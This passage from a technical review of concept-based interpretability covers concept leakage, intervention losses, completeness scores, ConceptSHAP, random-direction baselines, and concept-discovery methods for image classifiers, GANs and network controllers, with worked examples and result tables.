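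### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy to get an explanation. So researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

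The paper describes leakage as benign when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual R to carry all the information about the species that the photograph contains and the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation requires that the information specific to a listed concept be in the part of the latent vector that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising the intervention loss maximises sufficiency, but there is no matching proof for localisation. The paper suggests that localisation follows because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected coordinate is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

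One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an otherwise ordinary network on the incomplete CUB task and overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when computing the intervention loss. Although the training did not explicitly require those neurons to predict concepts, they ranked birds by the right concept 80.8% of the time, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

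*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that a correction can raise the model's error by any chosen amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The argument therefore can't guarantee that a correction won't raise the error. The proof uses a constructed case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

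Correcting a concept score can cause problems because the residual stays fixed. The label predictor is trained on concept scores and residual values that occur together, including the concept predictor's usual mistakes, so changing only the score can produce a combination that was absent from training.

### Corrections that stop partway

The intervention loss trains a model for the case where a user has corrected every concept, but a user may correct only three out of fifty. Verghese and colleagues measured the effect of partial corrections, using CUB labels for individual photographs. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models on each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss, a measure of error, after each step. They counted a step as harmful if the loss was higher than before any correction.

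Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With it, the same corrections lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful stage. Lists missing more concepts tended to produce more harm.

For the third model, the researchers added a monotonic loss, which penalises each correction that makes the answer worse. The share of correction orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the typical largest rise in loss within an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three models.

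The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes every increase, however small. The typical worst rise was about a quarter of the harm that full corrections did in the untreated models. But these rises are averages over many photographs, and a small average rise can hide a confident wrong answer about one bird. Random orders may also be unrealistic, since a person would probably start with the concepts that look most doubtful.

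### A residual that responds to corrections

Marcou and colleagues address the fixed residual directly. Their model treats the concept scores and the residual coordinates as jointly normal variables (before it converts them to yes-or-no values) and learns how they vary together. When somebody corrects the concepts, the expected residual moves from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Here z_c − μ_c is the person's change to the concept scores, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_rc is the covariance between the residual and the concepts. For example, with one concept of variance 1, one residual coordinate, and a covariance of 0.5 between them, a correction that raises the concept score by 2 raises the expected residual by 1.

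The model had 20 residual coordinates in the main comparison. The figures below are species accuracies before any correction.

| Model | 112 concepts | 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% |
| Stochastic bottleneck without a residual | 71.3% | 49.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Residual model without the intervention loss | 70.9% | 64.4% |
| Residual model with the intervention loss | 71.8% | 68.2% |

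A concept embedding model represents each concept by a whole vector, which allows leakage. This model and both residual models lose far less accuracy than the stochastic bottleneck when the concept list is shortened. Small differences between the columns should carry little weight, because the ordinary network also loses four points even though it doesn't use the concepts.

After a person corrects all 22 concepts, the residual model trained with the intervention loss exceeds 90% accuracy. A linear classifier given the true concept values reaches 84.9%, so the residual adds information that the concepts lack. The intervention loss is essential when the residual is large, because with 500 residual coordinates and no intervention loss, corrections leave accuracy almost unchanged.

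Marcou and colleagues also point out a weakness in their method. If the concepts and the residual barely vary together for a given photograph, correcting a concept hardly changes the residual, and the model behaves much like a hybrid model with a fixed residual.

### Can the scores still explain the answer?

Even if a model responds well to corrections, its concept scores can mislead someone who reads them as reasons for its predictions. If the coordinate for "black wings" also encodes the beak, a large weight on it doesn't show that the wings matter. Almudévar and colleagues object to leakage for this reason. Other critics worry that leakage lets the label predictor exploit accidental patterns in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concern but regards it as a problem for neural networks in general.

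On the meaning of the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics seldom define interpretability in a testable way. The paper tests it by comparing the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid with those in the independently trained bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 shared by two independently trained bottlenecks with different random starts. Without the intervention loss, only 2.01 matched.

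This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the listed concepts in a similar way, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its answers, because 500 small residual weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's lead of 26 percentage points over the other model suggests that the residual often determines which species the hybrid predicts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that any model with an incomplete list can give only a partial explanation, so the more accurate one is the better choice. This holds for a birdwatcher who wants to know why a bird belongs to its species, and who would therefore want the hybrid, but not for an auditor who wants to know why the model gave its answer. The auditor could reasonably prefer a hard bottleneck because, unlike in a hybrid, the listed values completely determine the answer, even when it is wrong.

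Designers can at least use leakage to detect a poor concept list. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* suggests comparing soft scores with hard values, because a large advantage for the soft scores may mean that the concepts are wrong for the task. The comparison can't identify the missing concepts. Marcou and colleagues hope that the covariances between concepts and residual will help identify them, but leave this for future work. Researchers could check any concepts proposed for the incomplete version of CUB against the 90 they deleted, but a designer with a new task has no such list.

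## Animal classifiers and the test of recovering the model's answers from concepts

In a bottleneck model, a missing concept can reduce accuracy because the label predictor has little other input. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to an ordinary trained network. It rebuilds one layer from the concept scores alone and measures how much of the network's accuracy remains. This test doesn't require knowing in advance which concepts are missing.

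### The completeness score

As before, write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), split at the chosen layer. One convolutional layer of VGG16, for example, has activations for a 7 × 7 grid of positions in the image, with 512 at each. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At each position, take the dot product of the activations with each concept vector, after scaling both to length one.
2. Replace any dot product below a chosen threshold with zero, because a low value means only that this part of the image does not resemble the concept. Rescale the results at each position to length one and join them into one long list, C(x). Ten concepts and 49 positions give 490 numbers.
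3. Train a small neural network, the decoder D, to turn C(x) back into a full set of activations. Yeh and colleagues used two layers with 500 hidden units.
4. Feed the rebuilt activations into g, which stays exactly as it was, and count how often the answer is right.

The completeness score η compares this accuracy with the original network's, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both:

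η = (accuracy of g(D(C(x))) − chance) ÷ (accuracy of f(x) − chance)

Formally, the numerator of the completeness score uses the best accuracy that any decoder can reach on the validation images. As an invented example, suppose a network sorts photographs into 50 equally common kinds of animal, so guessing is right 2% of the time. If the network is right 90% of the time and the version rebuilt from concepts is right 79% of the time, the completeness score is (79 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 0.875.

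Keeping g fixed ties the score to the network under study and saves computing time because only the decoder needs training. But as Kůr and colleagues point out, the score measures agreement with the true labels, not with the network's own answers. If the original and rebuilt networks each classify 90% of the photographs correctly, the completeness score is 1, but they could make their mistakes on different photographs and so disagree on up to 20% of the set.

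Yeh and colleagues suggest that if the score is high but people can't understand the concepts, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

### One concept short of everything

Leaving just one concept off a list can make it impossible to recover any of the model's output from the rest. Yeh and colleagues imagine an input with m features, each present or absent with equal probability, and a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present (the exclusive or, or XOR, rule). Each concept is one of the features.

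Suppose we know that the first of three features is present and the second is absent. If the third is absent, the total is one and the answer is "yes". If it is present, the total is two and the answer is "no". The third feature is equally likely to be present or absent, so our best guess is right half the time. That is no better than chance, so the completeness score is zero. The score is also zero if we know 99 features out of 100, and it rises to 1 once we know the last one.

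TCAV may miss these concepts even with the full list, because adding a feature turns "no" into "yes" for some inputs and "yes" into "no" for others. The derivative along any one concept would therefore be positive for about half of the inputs in a class, giving a TCAV score near 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2020, called this example more "pathological" than typical, because a subset of concepts usually provides partial information. This is true of the bird attributes, where 22 of the 112 were enough to identify 84.9% of the birds. The example still shows that a list can't be judged by the fraction of relevant concepts on it.

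### Dividing the score among concepts

The XOR network also makes it hard to say how much each concept matters. Whichever feature comes last seems to contribute everything and the others nothing, although all of them play the same part. Yeh and colleagues solve this with ConceptSHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It imagines adding the concepts in every possible order, notes how much the completeness score rises when each concept joins, and averages the rises:

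sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! ÷ m!] × [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. The factorial factor is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before cᵢ. In the XOR network, a concept adds something only when it comes last, which happens in 1/m of the orders, so each concept gets 1/m.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "grass" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "long ears" alone 0.5, and both together 0.9. Grass adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. Long ears adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4.

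The two shares add up to 0.9. Yeh and colleagues list this as one of four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The others are that interchangeable concepts get equal shares, that a concept that never changes the score gets zero, and that when completeness scores are added, the shares add too, which lets the researchers calculate shares for each class. Unlike TCAV scores, these shares have a fixed total, and an analyst can see how far it falls short of 1.

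A concept's share still depends on which other concepts are on the list. If the analyst adds an exact copy of "grass", the original and the copy split the credit, so grass looks less important although the network hasn't changed. Calculating exact shares also takes a lot of computation, because 53 concepts form about 9 million billion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression.

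### Shapes, animals and film reviews

The completeness score applies to any set of vectors, including those that people choose, but Yeh and colleagues tested it on vectors found by an algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and the decoder together so that the rebuilt network gives the right label. To make the vectors easier to interpret, it also favours those that lie close to their most similar image patches and far from each other. These experiments test whether completeness can guide a search for concepts, but they don't measure how complete a typical human list is.

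The researchers started with artificial images for which they knew the right concepts. Each image contained up to 15 shapes in random colours. A network predicted 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For instance, one label was "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The network was 99.9% accurate.

Each search method then had to find five concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions along which the activations vary most. K-means groups similar patches and uses each group's average. ACE also groups pieces of images, and the researchers used TCAV scores to choose among its groups. Twenty graduate students judged the results, eight for each method. They looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common.

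| Search method | Correct shapes out of 5 | Alignment with the true shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.86 |
| ACE on square patches | 3.00 | 0.74 |
| ACE on image segments | 2.75 | not measured |

Alignment is the average accuracy with which the best-matching vectors detect the five shapes. The completeness-based search had an advantage over PCA and k-means because it used the labels. PCA's five directions cover as much variance as any five can, yet students found fewer than four of the five shapes in them on average. One PCA concept showed two shapes in every patch.

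The researchers used 29,870 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and an Inception-V3 network that was 90% accurate. They searched for 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Their method had higher completeness than any other they compared, and its completeness stayed above 0.9 across a wide range of weights on interpretability. Completeness was much lower when they left the completeness term out of the search.

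Some of the 53 concepts were parts of animals, such as an oval head with large round black eyes, which mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Others were backgrounds. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and other concepts resembled sky or sea, sand, and an asphalt road. Someone choosing concepts from a zoology book would probably have left out the backgrounds.

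For the 2020 version of the paper, Yeh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the animal concepts. Ten people saw four patches for a concept and picked a fifth from three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They were right 73.3% of the time for the completeness-based concepts, 60% for k-means and 26.7% for PCA. With only three concepts and 30 answers per method, the lead over k-means was 22 correct answers to 18, which could easily be luck. The researchers also tested only three of the 53 concepts, chosen from the most important ones for three classes.

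The third network sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts, each based on fragments of ten words, had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the concepts recovered an accuracy of about 89%. Two concepts were negative, one responding to words such as "worst" and "awful" and the other to words such as "not" and "never". The third covered remarks about the plot, and the fourth covered praise such as "excellent". Their ConceptSHAP values were, in that order, 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These should add up to 0.97 but add up to 0.90, perhaps because they are estimates.

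In another test on the reviews, which did not use the decoder, the researchers added five fragments typical of one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the network's average score, where higher means more positive. The average was 0.516 before the additions. The two negative concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, and the other two raised it to 0.594 and 0.678. Adding five random sentences instead, a control requested by a peer reviewer, gave 0.498. This is good evidence that the network responds to the kinds of phrases these concepts stand for.

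### What random directions score

The weak point of the completeness score is the decoder. A random direction means nothing to a person, but its score mixes information from many activations, and a trained decoder may be able to unmix it. Taken literally, the definition allows any decoder at all. A few random directions give almost every photograph in a finite collection its own combination of scores, so some decoder could look up the right label for each one. In practice, the decoder has a limited size and learns from separate training images, which prevents simple look-up but leaves plenty of flexibility.

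The natural check is to score an equal number of random directions. Yeh and colleagues compared their concepts with those of other search methods but did not report this baseline, so we don't know how close four random directions would have come to their score of 0.97 on film reviews. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how far the score depends on the decoder's design and the choice of layer. Yeh and colleagues had advised starting near the output and moving back until reaching a layer that the user is happy with. The reviewer found this very subjective but was satisfied by their reply.

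In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja ran a check with random directions on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. They worked at the last layer before the output, where the network multiplies the activations by a set of weights to compute each class score. These weights are a perfect explanation, in which each class has one direction and an importance equal to the length of its weight vector. Kumar and Ahuja then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomized the directions as well. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation the highest possible score and the random ones lower scores.

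They compared a decoder like Yeh and colleagues' with their own measure, SURF. In SURF, the score for a class is the sum of its concept scores multiplied by their importances, and nothing is trained. The percentages are how often each method reproduced the network's answer. The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

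| Explanation | Learned decoder, same answer | SURF, same answer | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Own directions, random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random directions and importances | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

So the learned decoder recovered nearly all of the network's answers from random directions and very few from the network's own weights. If there was one random direction per class, as in the perfect explanation, those directions would have covered only about 5% of the layer's variance on average. Another weakness of the decoder is that it ignores importances, so making them random did not change its results (middle row). With random importances, SURF still recovered the network's top answer 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities were badly wrong, so a measure that counts only the top answer can miss large errors.

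A defender of the completeness score could fairly reply that it was only meant to measure information, and that random directions do contain information about the answer. On this view, 97.6% is a correct result, and the mistake would be to treat a high score as evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The 9.0% is harder to defend, because the network's own weights contain everything needed to compute its answers. The low figure must therefore come from how the decoder was trained or used. The training target mattered. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the decoder to match the class scores rather than to pick the right class, it recovered about 6% of the answers from either set of directions.

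These results come from the final layer of one network, whereas Yeh and colleagues worked with convolutional layers. The results prove that meaningless directions can score well, but not that the animal concepts were meaningless. Still, a completeness score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the random baseline.

Kumar and Ahuja want a simple rule because a person reading an explanation has to connect the concepts to the answer, and can't do that by working through a decoder with a million parameters. By this standard, existing methods did poorly. With five concepts per class, Yeh and colleagues' method reproduced 6.3% of the network's answers and had a probability error of 0.882, about the same as random directions. Adding more concepts helped little or not at all. The best of the seven methods was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and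 rebuilds each latent vector from a few of them. It reproduced 99.2% of the answers with a probability error of 0.195.

The comparison disadvantages Yeh and colleagues' method, though. Their search fits the vectors for use with a nonlinear decoder, which SURF removes. ConceptSHAP values are also shares of accuracy, so there is no particular reason why multiplying them by concept scores should give class scores. SURF itself works only at the final layer, because the network after any earlier layer is nonlinear and a weighted sum can't replace it.

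### From rebuilding the layer to rebuilding the output

Another way to avoid relying on a flexible decoder's accuracy is to ask how well it rebuilds the activations themselves. The bound that Kůr and colleagues prove on the output error involves three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The reconstruction error (RE) is the typical distance between the true activations h(x) and the rebuilt ones D(C(x)).
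- The fidelity error (FE) is the typical distance between the network's output g(h(x)) and the output from the rebuilt activations, g(D(C(x))).
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve, whether or not it uses g.

All three compare the rebuilt version with the network itself, so the true labels play no part. The result is a chain of inequalities:

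MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

L is the Lipschitz constant of g, a number such that g never turns a change of size s in the activations into a change of more than L × s in the output. For every input, then,

‖g(h(x)) − g(D(C(x)))‖ ≤ L × ‖h(x) − D(C(x))‖

Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking square roots gives FE ≤ L × RE. The other inequality holds because MCE is the smallest error over a set of functions that includes decoding the concept scores and then applying g, so it can't be larger than the error of that function.

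If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the output error is at most 0.2, however the decoder works. The guarantee weakens when L is large, as it can be when many layers remain. Yeh and colleagues point out that PCA minimises reconstruction error for a given number of directions, but maximises a version of their completeness score only under very strict conditions, including that g preserves distances. The errors are averages, so a small one doesn't guarantee the right answer for any particular photograph.

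The converse fails because g need not depend on every part of the layer, as in the example with two coordinates. The final step of an ImageNet ResNet-50 is a linear map from 2,048 activations to 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any score. A concept set could miss all of them, reconstruct the activations badly, and still recover the output exactly.

Kůr and colleagues measured the errors on this network with 5, 25 and 50 concepts, using PCA, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and two other methods. They also tried to improve on using the decoder followed by g to get from concepts to outputs. The best alternatives they found reduced the output error by at most about 9%, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from information lost in the conversion to concepts.

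TCAV and similar methods have no decoder, so these guarantees don't apply directly to a human-chosen list. But an analyst can supply one by projecting each latent vector onto the concept subspace, measured from the average vector. The squared reconstruction error is then the variance that the concepts fail to cover, and the chain becomes

output error ≤ L × √((1 − variance coverage) × total variance)

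This bound links two of the meanings of "representative", but only loosely when the list of concepts is short. Because of the square root, raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the bound by about two-thirds, whereas raising it from 0% to 5% cuts it by less than 3%. An analyst whose concepts cover little of the layer learns almost nothing about the output from the bound and has to measure the output error directly.

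## Directions found in image models first and named afterwards

Measuring the error of a concept list shows how much the list misses but doesn't identify the missing concepts. Concept discovery instead extracts directions or subspaces from the activations first and names them afterwards. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, see this as a way to avoid the bias of human-chosen lists. They add that the relevant concepts may be hard to define in fields such as biology and chemistry.

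### A police van in five subspaces

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let a concept be a subspace of any size instead of a single direction. Training gives a network no reason to put everything about tires on one line, or to keep tires at right angles to windows. MCD works in four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the network and record the last convolutional layer's latent vector at each position in each image.
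2. Write each vector as a weighted sum of as few of the other vectors as possible. Vectors that help to rebuild one another probably lie in the same subspace, so put them in one group. This is sparse subspace clustering.
3. Apply PCA to each group and keep its main directions. They span the concept's subspace.
4. Collect every direction at right angles to all the concepts. This is the orthogonal complement, and it serves as an explicit remainder.

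If no concept's directions can be built from those of the others, each latent vector a splits in exactly one way into a part pᵢ for each of the n concepts and a remainder r. After this layer, the network only averages over positions and takes a dot product with the class's weight vector w, so the class score splits in the same way:

score = p₁·w + … + pₙ·w + r·w + b

where b is a constant. For one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found five concepts, which they tentatively called windows and livery, livery, blue lights, building and tires. The first two contributed most, and all five raised the score. The remainder covered mainly the background and was the only part that lowered it. Someone listing the parts of a police van would hardly have thought of "building".

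The contributions always add up exactly because the remainder includes whatever the concepts leave out. This would be true even of random subspaces, so we can't use the sum to judge whether the concepts are good.

### Half of the weight vector

To measure how much the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues look at the weight vector itself:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² ÷ |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of w in the orthogonal complement. Unlike the accuracy-based score of Yeh and colleagues, η can be computed without a decoder or test images. In the police van example, the researchers chose the number of concepts to reach η = 0.5, which leaves half of the weight vector's squared length in the remainder.

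η weighs directions by the classifier's weights, whatever their variance in the data. Take the latent space with two independent coordinates, of variance 9 and 1, but suppose now that the class score is their sum, so that w = (1, 1). A concept along either coordinate has η = 0.5. Yet the first coordinate accounts for 90% of the variation in the score and the second for only 10%. A high η can also be uninformative. A single concept pointing along w has η = 1, and it tells a reader only that the network has a direction for police vans.

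Across ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach η = 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. This difference matters a great deal if people can handle only about 32 concepts. MCD leaves fewer concepts to name, but each has 44.2 dimensions on average, so a typical explanation takes up roughly 210 dimensions, more than PCA uses. Random subspaces of that total size would have an η of about 0.1, since the layer has 2,048 dimensions.

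The same number of concepts can also cover very different amounts of two networks with the same architecture. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for a ResNet-50 with its original weights and 0.49 for a ResNet-50 trained by a newer procedure. Across the ten classes, η was lower for the second network with 30 concepts than for the first with three.

### Erasing concepts from photographs

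Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect the network's predictions by erasing them from test images. They assigned each region of an image to its most active concept, removed the regions in order of their contribution to the class score, and filled the gaps by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into them. If the concepts and their contributions are right, accuracy should fall steeply as the erased area grows.

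Accuracy fell more steeply with MCD than with ACE or a version that used k-means clustering. With PCA, or with subspaces forced to be at right angles, accuracy fell after the first concept and then levelled off, because these methods had put nearly everything relevant into one concept. A steep fall alone doesn't show that an explanation is useful, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest fall.

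The test also never erased regions assigned to the remainder, so it can't show how much the network relies on them. Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests more generally, because nobody can be sure that an edit removes one concept completely and leaves the others unchanged, and because a network may behave unpredictably on images unlike any real ones. Inpainting reduces the second problem by making the edited images more realistic, but it does little about the first.

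### Can people recognise the subspaces?

Vielhaben and colleagues chose not to make their concepts easier to understand, because doing so could make the network look more interpretable than it is. They didn't test whether people understood the results. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presented such a test and a modified method, HU-MCD.

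HU-MCD first cuts each photograph into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. HU-MCD then runs each piece through the classifier and masks the rest of the image inside the classifier, which avoids the artefacts that a grey background would introduce. The remaining steps follow MCD.

The researchers showed 41 people a test image with one region highlighted, next to example images for five concepts from the same class. Participants chose the concept that best matched the region, though they could also select up to three concepts or none. A random choice of one concept would be right 20% of the time. Participants then marked the concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words.

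| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Recognised and given a distinct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues found that the MCD concepts for a class were often so alike that people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. The police van class has this problem too, since two of its five concepts involve livery.

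HU-MCD also exposed a likely shortcut. One of its concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph.

The drawback of this improvement is that HU-MCD looks for structure only among pieces of an image that resemble things people outline, because Segment Anything learned from outlines people had drawn. Human choice therefore affects the search before anyone names a direction. A pattern spread across the whole picture, such as a colour cast or a texture introduced by the camera, might never become a candidate.

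### A vocabulary for an image generator

Concept discovery can also start from a network that makes images. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) studies BigGAN, which turns a vector of random numbers and a class label, such as "kitchen", into a picture. For such generators, "latent space" usually means the space of these input vectors rather than a layer's activations. Moving the input vector along a direction changes the picture, so people can see what the direction does.

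A random direction tends to change many things at once, so the researchers adjusted each one until it changed a chosen layer's activations as little as possible. They repeated this for several layers because early layers control the broad composition and later ones control the details. They kept the directions for different layers at right angles to each other. They made 20 directions from each of 64 starting vectors, for a total of 1,280.

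Researchers paid people to describe, in a sentence or two, how each direction changed images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). After cleaning, the 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once and only 122 appeared in all four scenes. Among the most frequent terms, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", 32% were objects, and 20% concerned geometry, such as the viewing angle. People described one change to the cottage with the words "snow", "electric", "eerie" and "cold". A concept list made from object labels might have included "snow", but not the other three.

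Most descriptions mention several things, so Schwettmann and colleagues had to work out a direction for each word. They assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". If people describe (2, 1) as "dark mountain" and (0, 1) as "dark", for example, then "mountain" should be (2, 0). With thousands of descriptions, the equations have no exact solution, and the researchers used regression:

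minimise ‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

Each row of D is a direction that somebody described. The matching row of W has a 1 for every word in the description and a 0 for every other word. Each row of E is the resulting direction for one word. The last term keeps these word directions short, so that a rare word doesn't get an extreme one.

To check the results, the researchers showed new participants a picture and four altered versions, and asked which alteration matched a given word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 66% of the time on new pictures of the same kind of scene, and 44% of the time when the researchers combined two words by averaging their directions. When the researchers applied a word learned from one kind of scene to another, accuracy was 39%. (The paper calls this a majority, which its own figures contradict.) Accuracy also varied by word. Participants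 recognised "blue" in every trial with kitchens and lakes, but they recognised "table", one of the 20 most common words for kitchens, only 13% of the time, so a word that people often use doesn't necessarily have a direction that they can recognise.

The choice of starting directions also affected how many different words people used. In a comparison of 600 directions from each method, people used 3,156 different words for the adjusted directions, 2,975 for directions found with PCA, and 2,316 for random ones. People can apparently find words for almost any change in a picture. Vocabulary size is also a poor measure of coverage, because many words may correspond to nearly the same direction.

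### Ranking directions by their effect on the class

Graziani and colleagues return to classifiers and to single directions. They use singular value decomposition (SVD), a relative of PCA, to find perpendicular directions that summarise a layer's activations. They then rank these directions for each class by their effect on the output. The importance of a direction u is

average of (∇gₖ · u) × (a · u)

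over the class's images. The first factor is the directional derivative from TCAV, and the second measures how strongly the direction is present in the image. The researchers then compare this average with the values for other classes, so a direction ranks highly for police vans only if it matters more there than elsewhere. In the original example with two coordinates, where only the second determined the class, this ranking would give the first coordinate an importance of zero despite its 90% share of the variance.

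They applied the method to Inception-V3 and looked at the top direction for several ImageNet classes. The top direction for zebras responded to the striped coat, which confirmed what Kim and colleagues had found with a human-chosen concept. The one for bubbles responded to glossy reflections. The one for police vans responded to tires and painted graphics, but also to dogs' chests.

This doesn't show that dogs make the network more likely to answer "police van". The researchers attribute the mixture to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features share a direction. They therefore take the images that activate a direction most strongly, cluster them, and use each cluster's average activation as a new vector. For the police van, this gave one vector for graphics and another for dog fur. Another direction split into babies, teddy bears and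 necklaces. The new vectors represent clearer concepts, but unlike the SVD directions, they aren't at right angles to each other.

In a comparison of two similar classes, soccer balls and rugby balls, the most important direction for soccer balls followed the pattern on the ball, and the second followed its shape. For rugby balls, shape came first. The third direction responded to the players' jerseys and socks, which someone listing a ball's properties would probably have left out. ACE, another discovery method, had already suggested that jerseys matter for basketballs.

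The network's accuracy also seems to depend on these directions. Graziani and colleagues zeroed the weights most strongly involved in the top five directions, which reduced accuracy on validation images from 76.2% to 67.6%. Zeroing random weights reduced it only to 73.4%. This test removes whole neurons rather than directions, so some of the drop may come from other features those neurons carry.

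They also used the directions to look for unusual training images, and found drawings, blurred photographs, and pictures with two correct labels, such as one of a shovel beside a lawn mower. The network was right on 90% of the flagged images and 93% of the rest, compared with 92% of images flagged using random directions. This is a small advantage, especially since the method flagged 23% of the images it examined.

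### The work left for people

In a 30-person study by Graziani and colleagues, participants saw four image regions for one concept and one for another, and picked out the odd one 88% of the time. The result is encouraging but covers only the top direction for each of ten classes. In a shorter account of the method, *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (2023), Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in theory guarantees directions that people can understand, and that somebody has to confirm each candidate. Vielhaben and colleagues likewise expect that networks don't rely entirely on human-like features. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists ambiguous interpretation among the main problems of related models that learn their own concepts during training.

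The algorithm also affects which concepts people get to name. In the MCD experiments on golden retrievers, sparse subspace clustering separated the head from the fur, while the versions with perpendicular concepts merged them, even though the network was the same. Dropping the human-chosen list of concepts therefore removes one source of bias, but the algorithm's assumptions about the geometry of concepts introduce another. Analysts can at least compare several algorithms, which is harder to do with their own expectations.

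A language model can do some of the naming. *ConceptScope* (2025) shows such a model the image regions that activate a discovered concept and asks it for a two- or three-word name. Two sets of captions agreed well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted text to vectors. This agreement suggests that the pictures have an obvious common theme, but the network might be responding to something else they share.

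People still have to decide whether a named direction is a problem. For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a machine-learning researcher inspected ten PCA components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, looking for features that could make the network choose a class when the object was absent. This took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 such features remained, in 233 classes. Probably no one could have written that list in advance. But the layer has 2,048 dimensions, and the ten components for each class came from the 128 with the most variance. They were the ones whose visualisations the network most confidently assigned to the class. This is a sensible way to find strong shortcuts, but it would miss weak ones and those that work only in combination.

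## Network controllers and the share of latent variance spanned by experts' concepts

Network engineers have words for most of the conditions they deal with, such as "packet loss" and "high latency". A human-made concept list might therefore cover more of a latent space for network traffic than for photographs. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, measured this coverage for three systems that manage internet traffic. The concepts came from the explanation method introduced in *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025).

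### Three controllers and their concept lists

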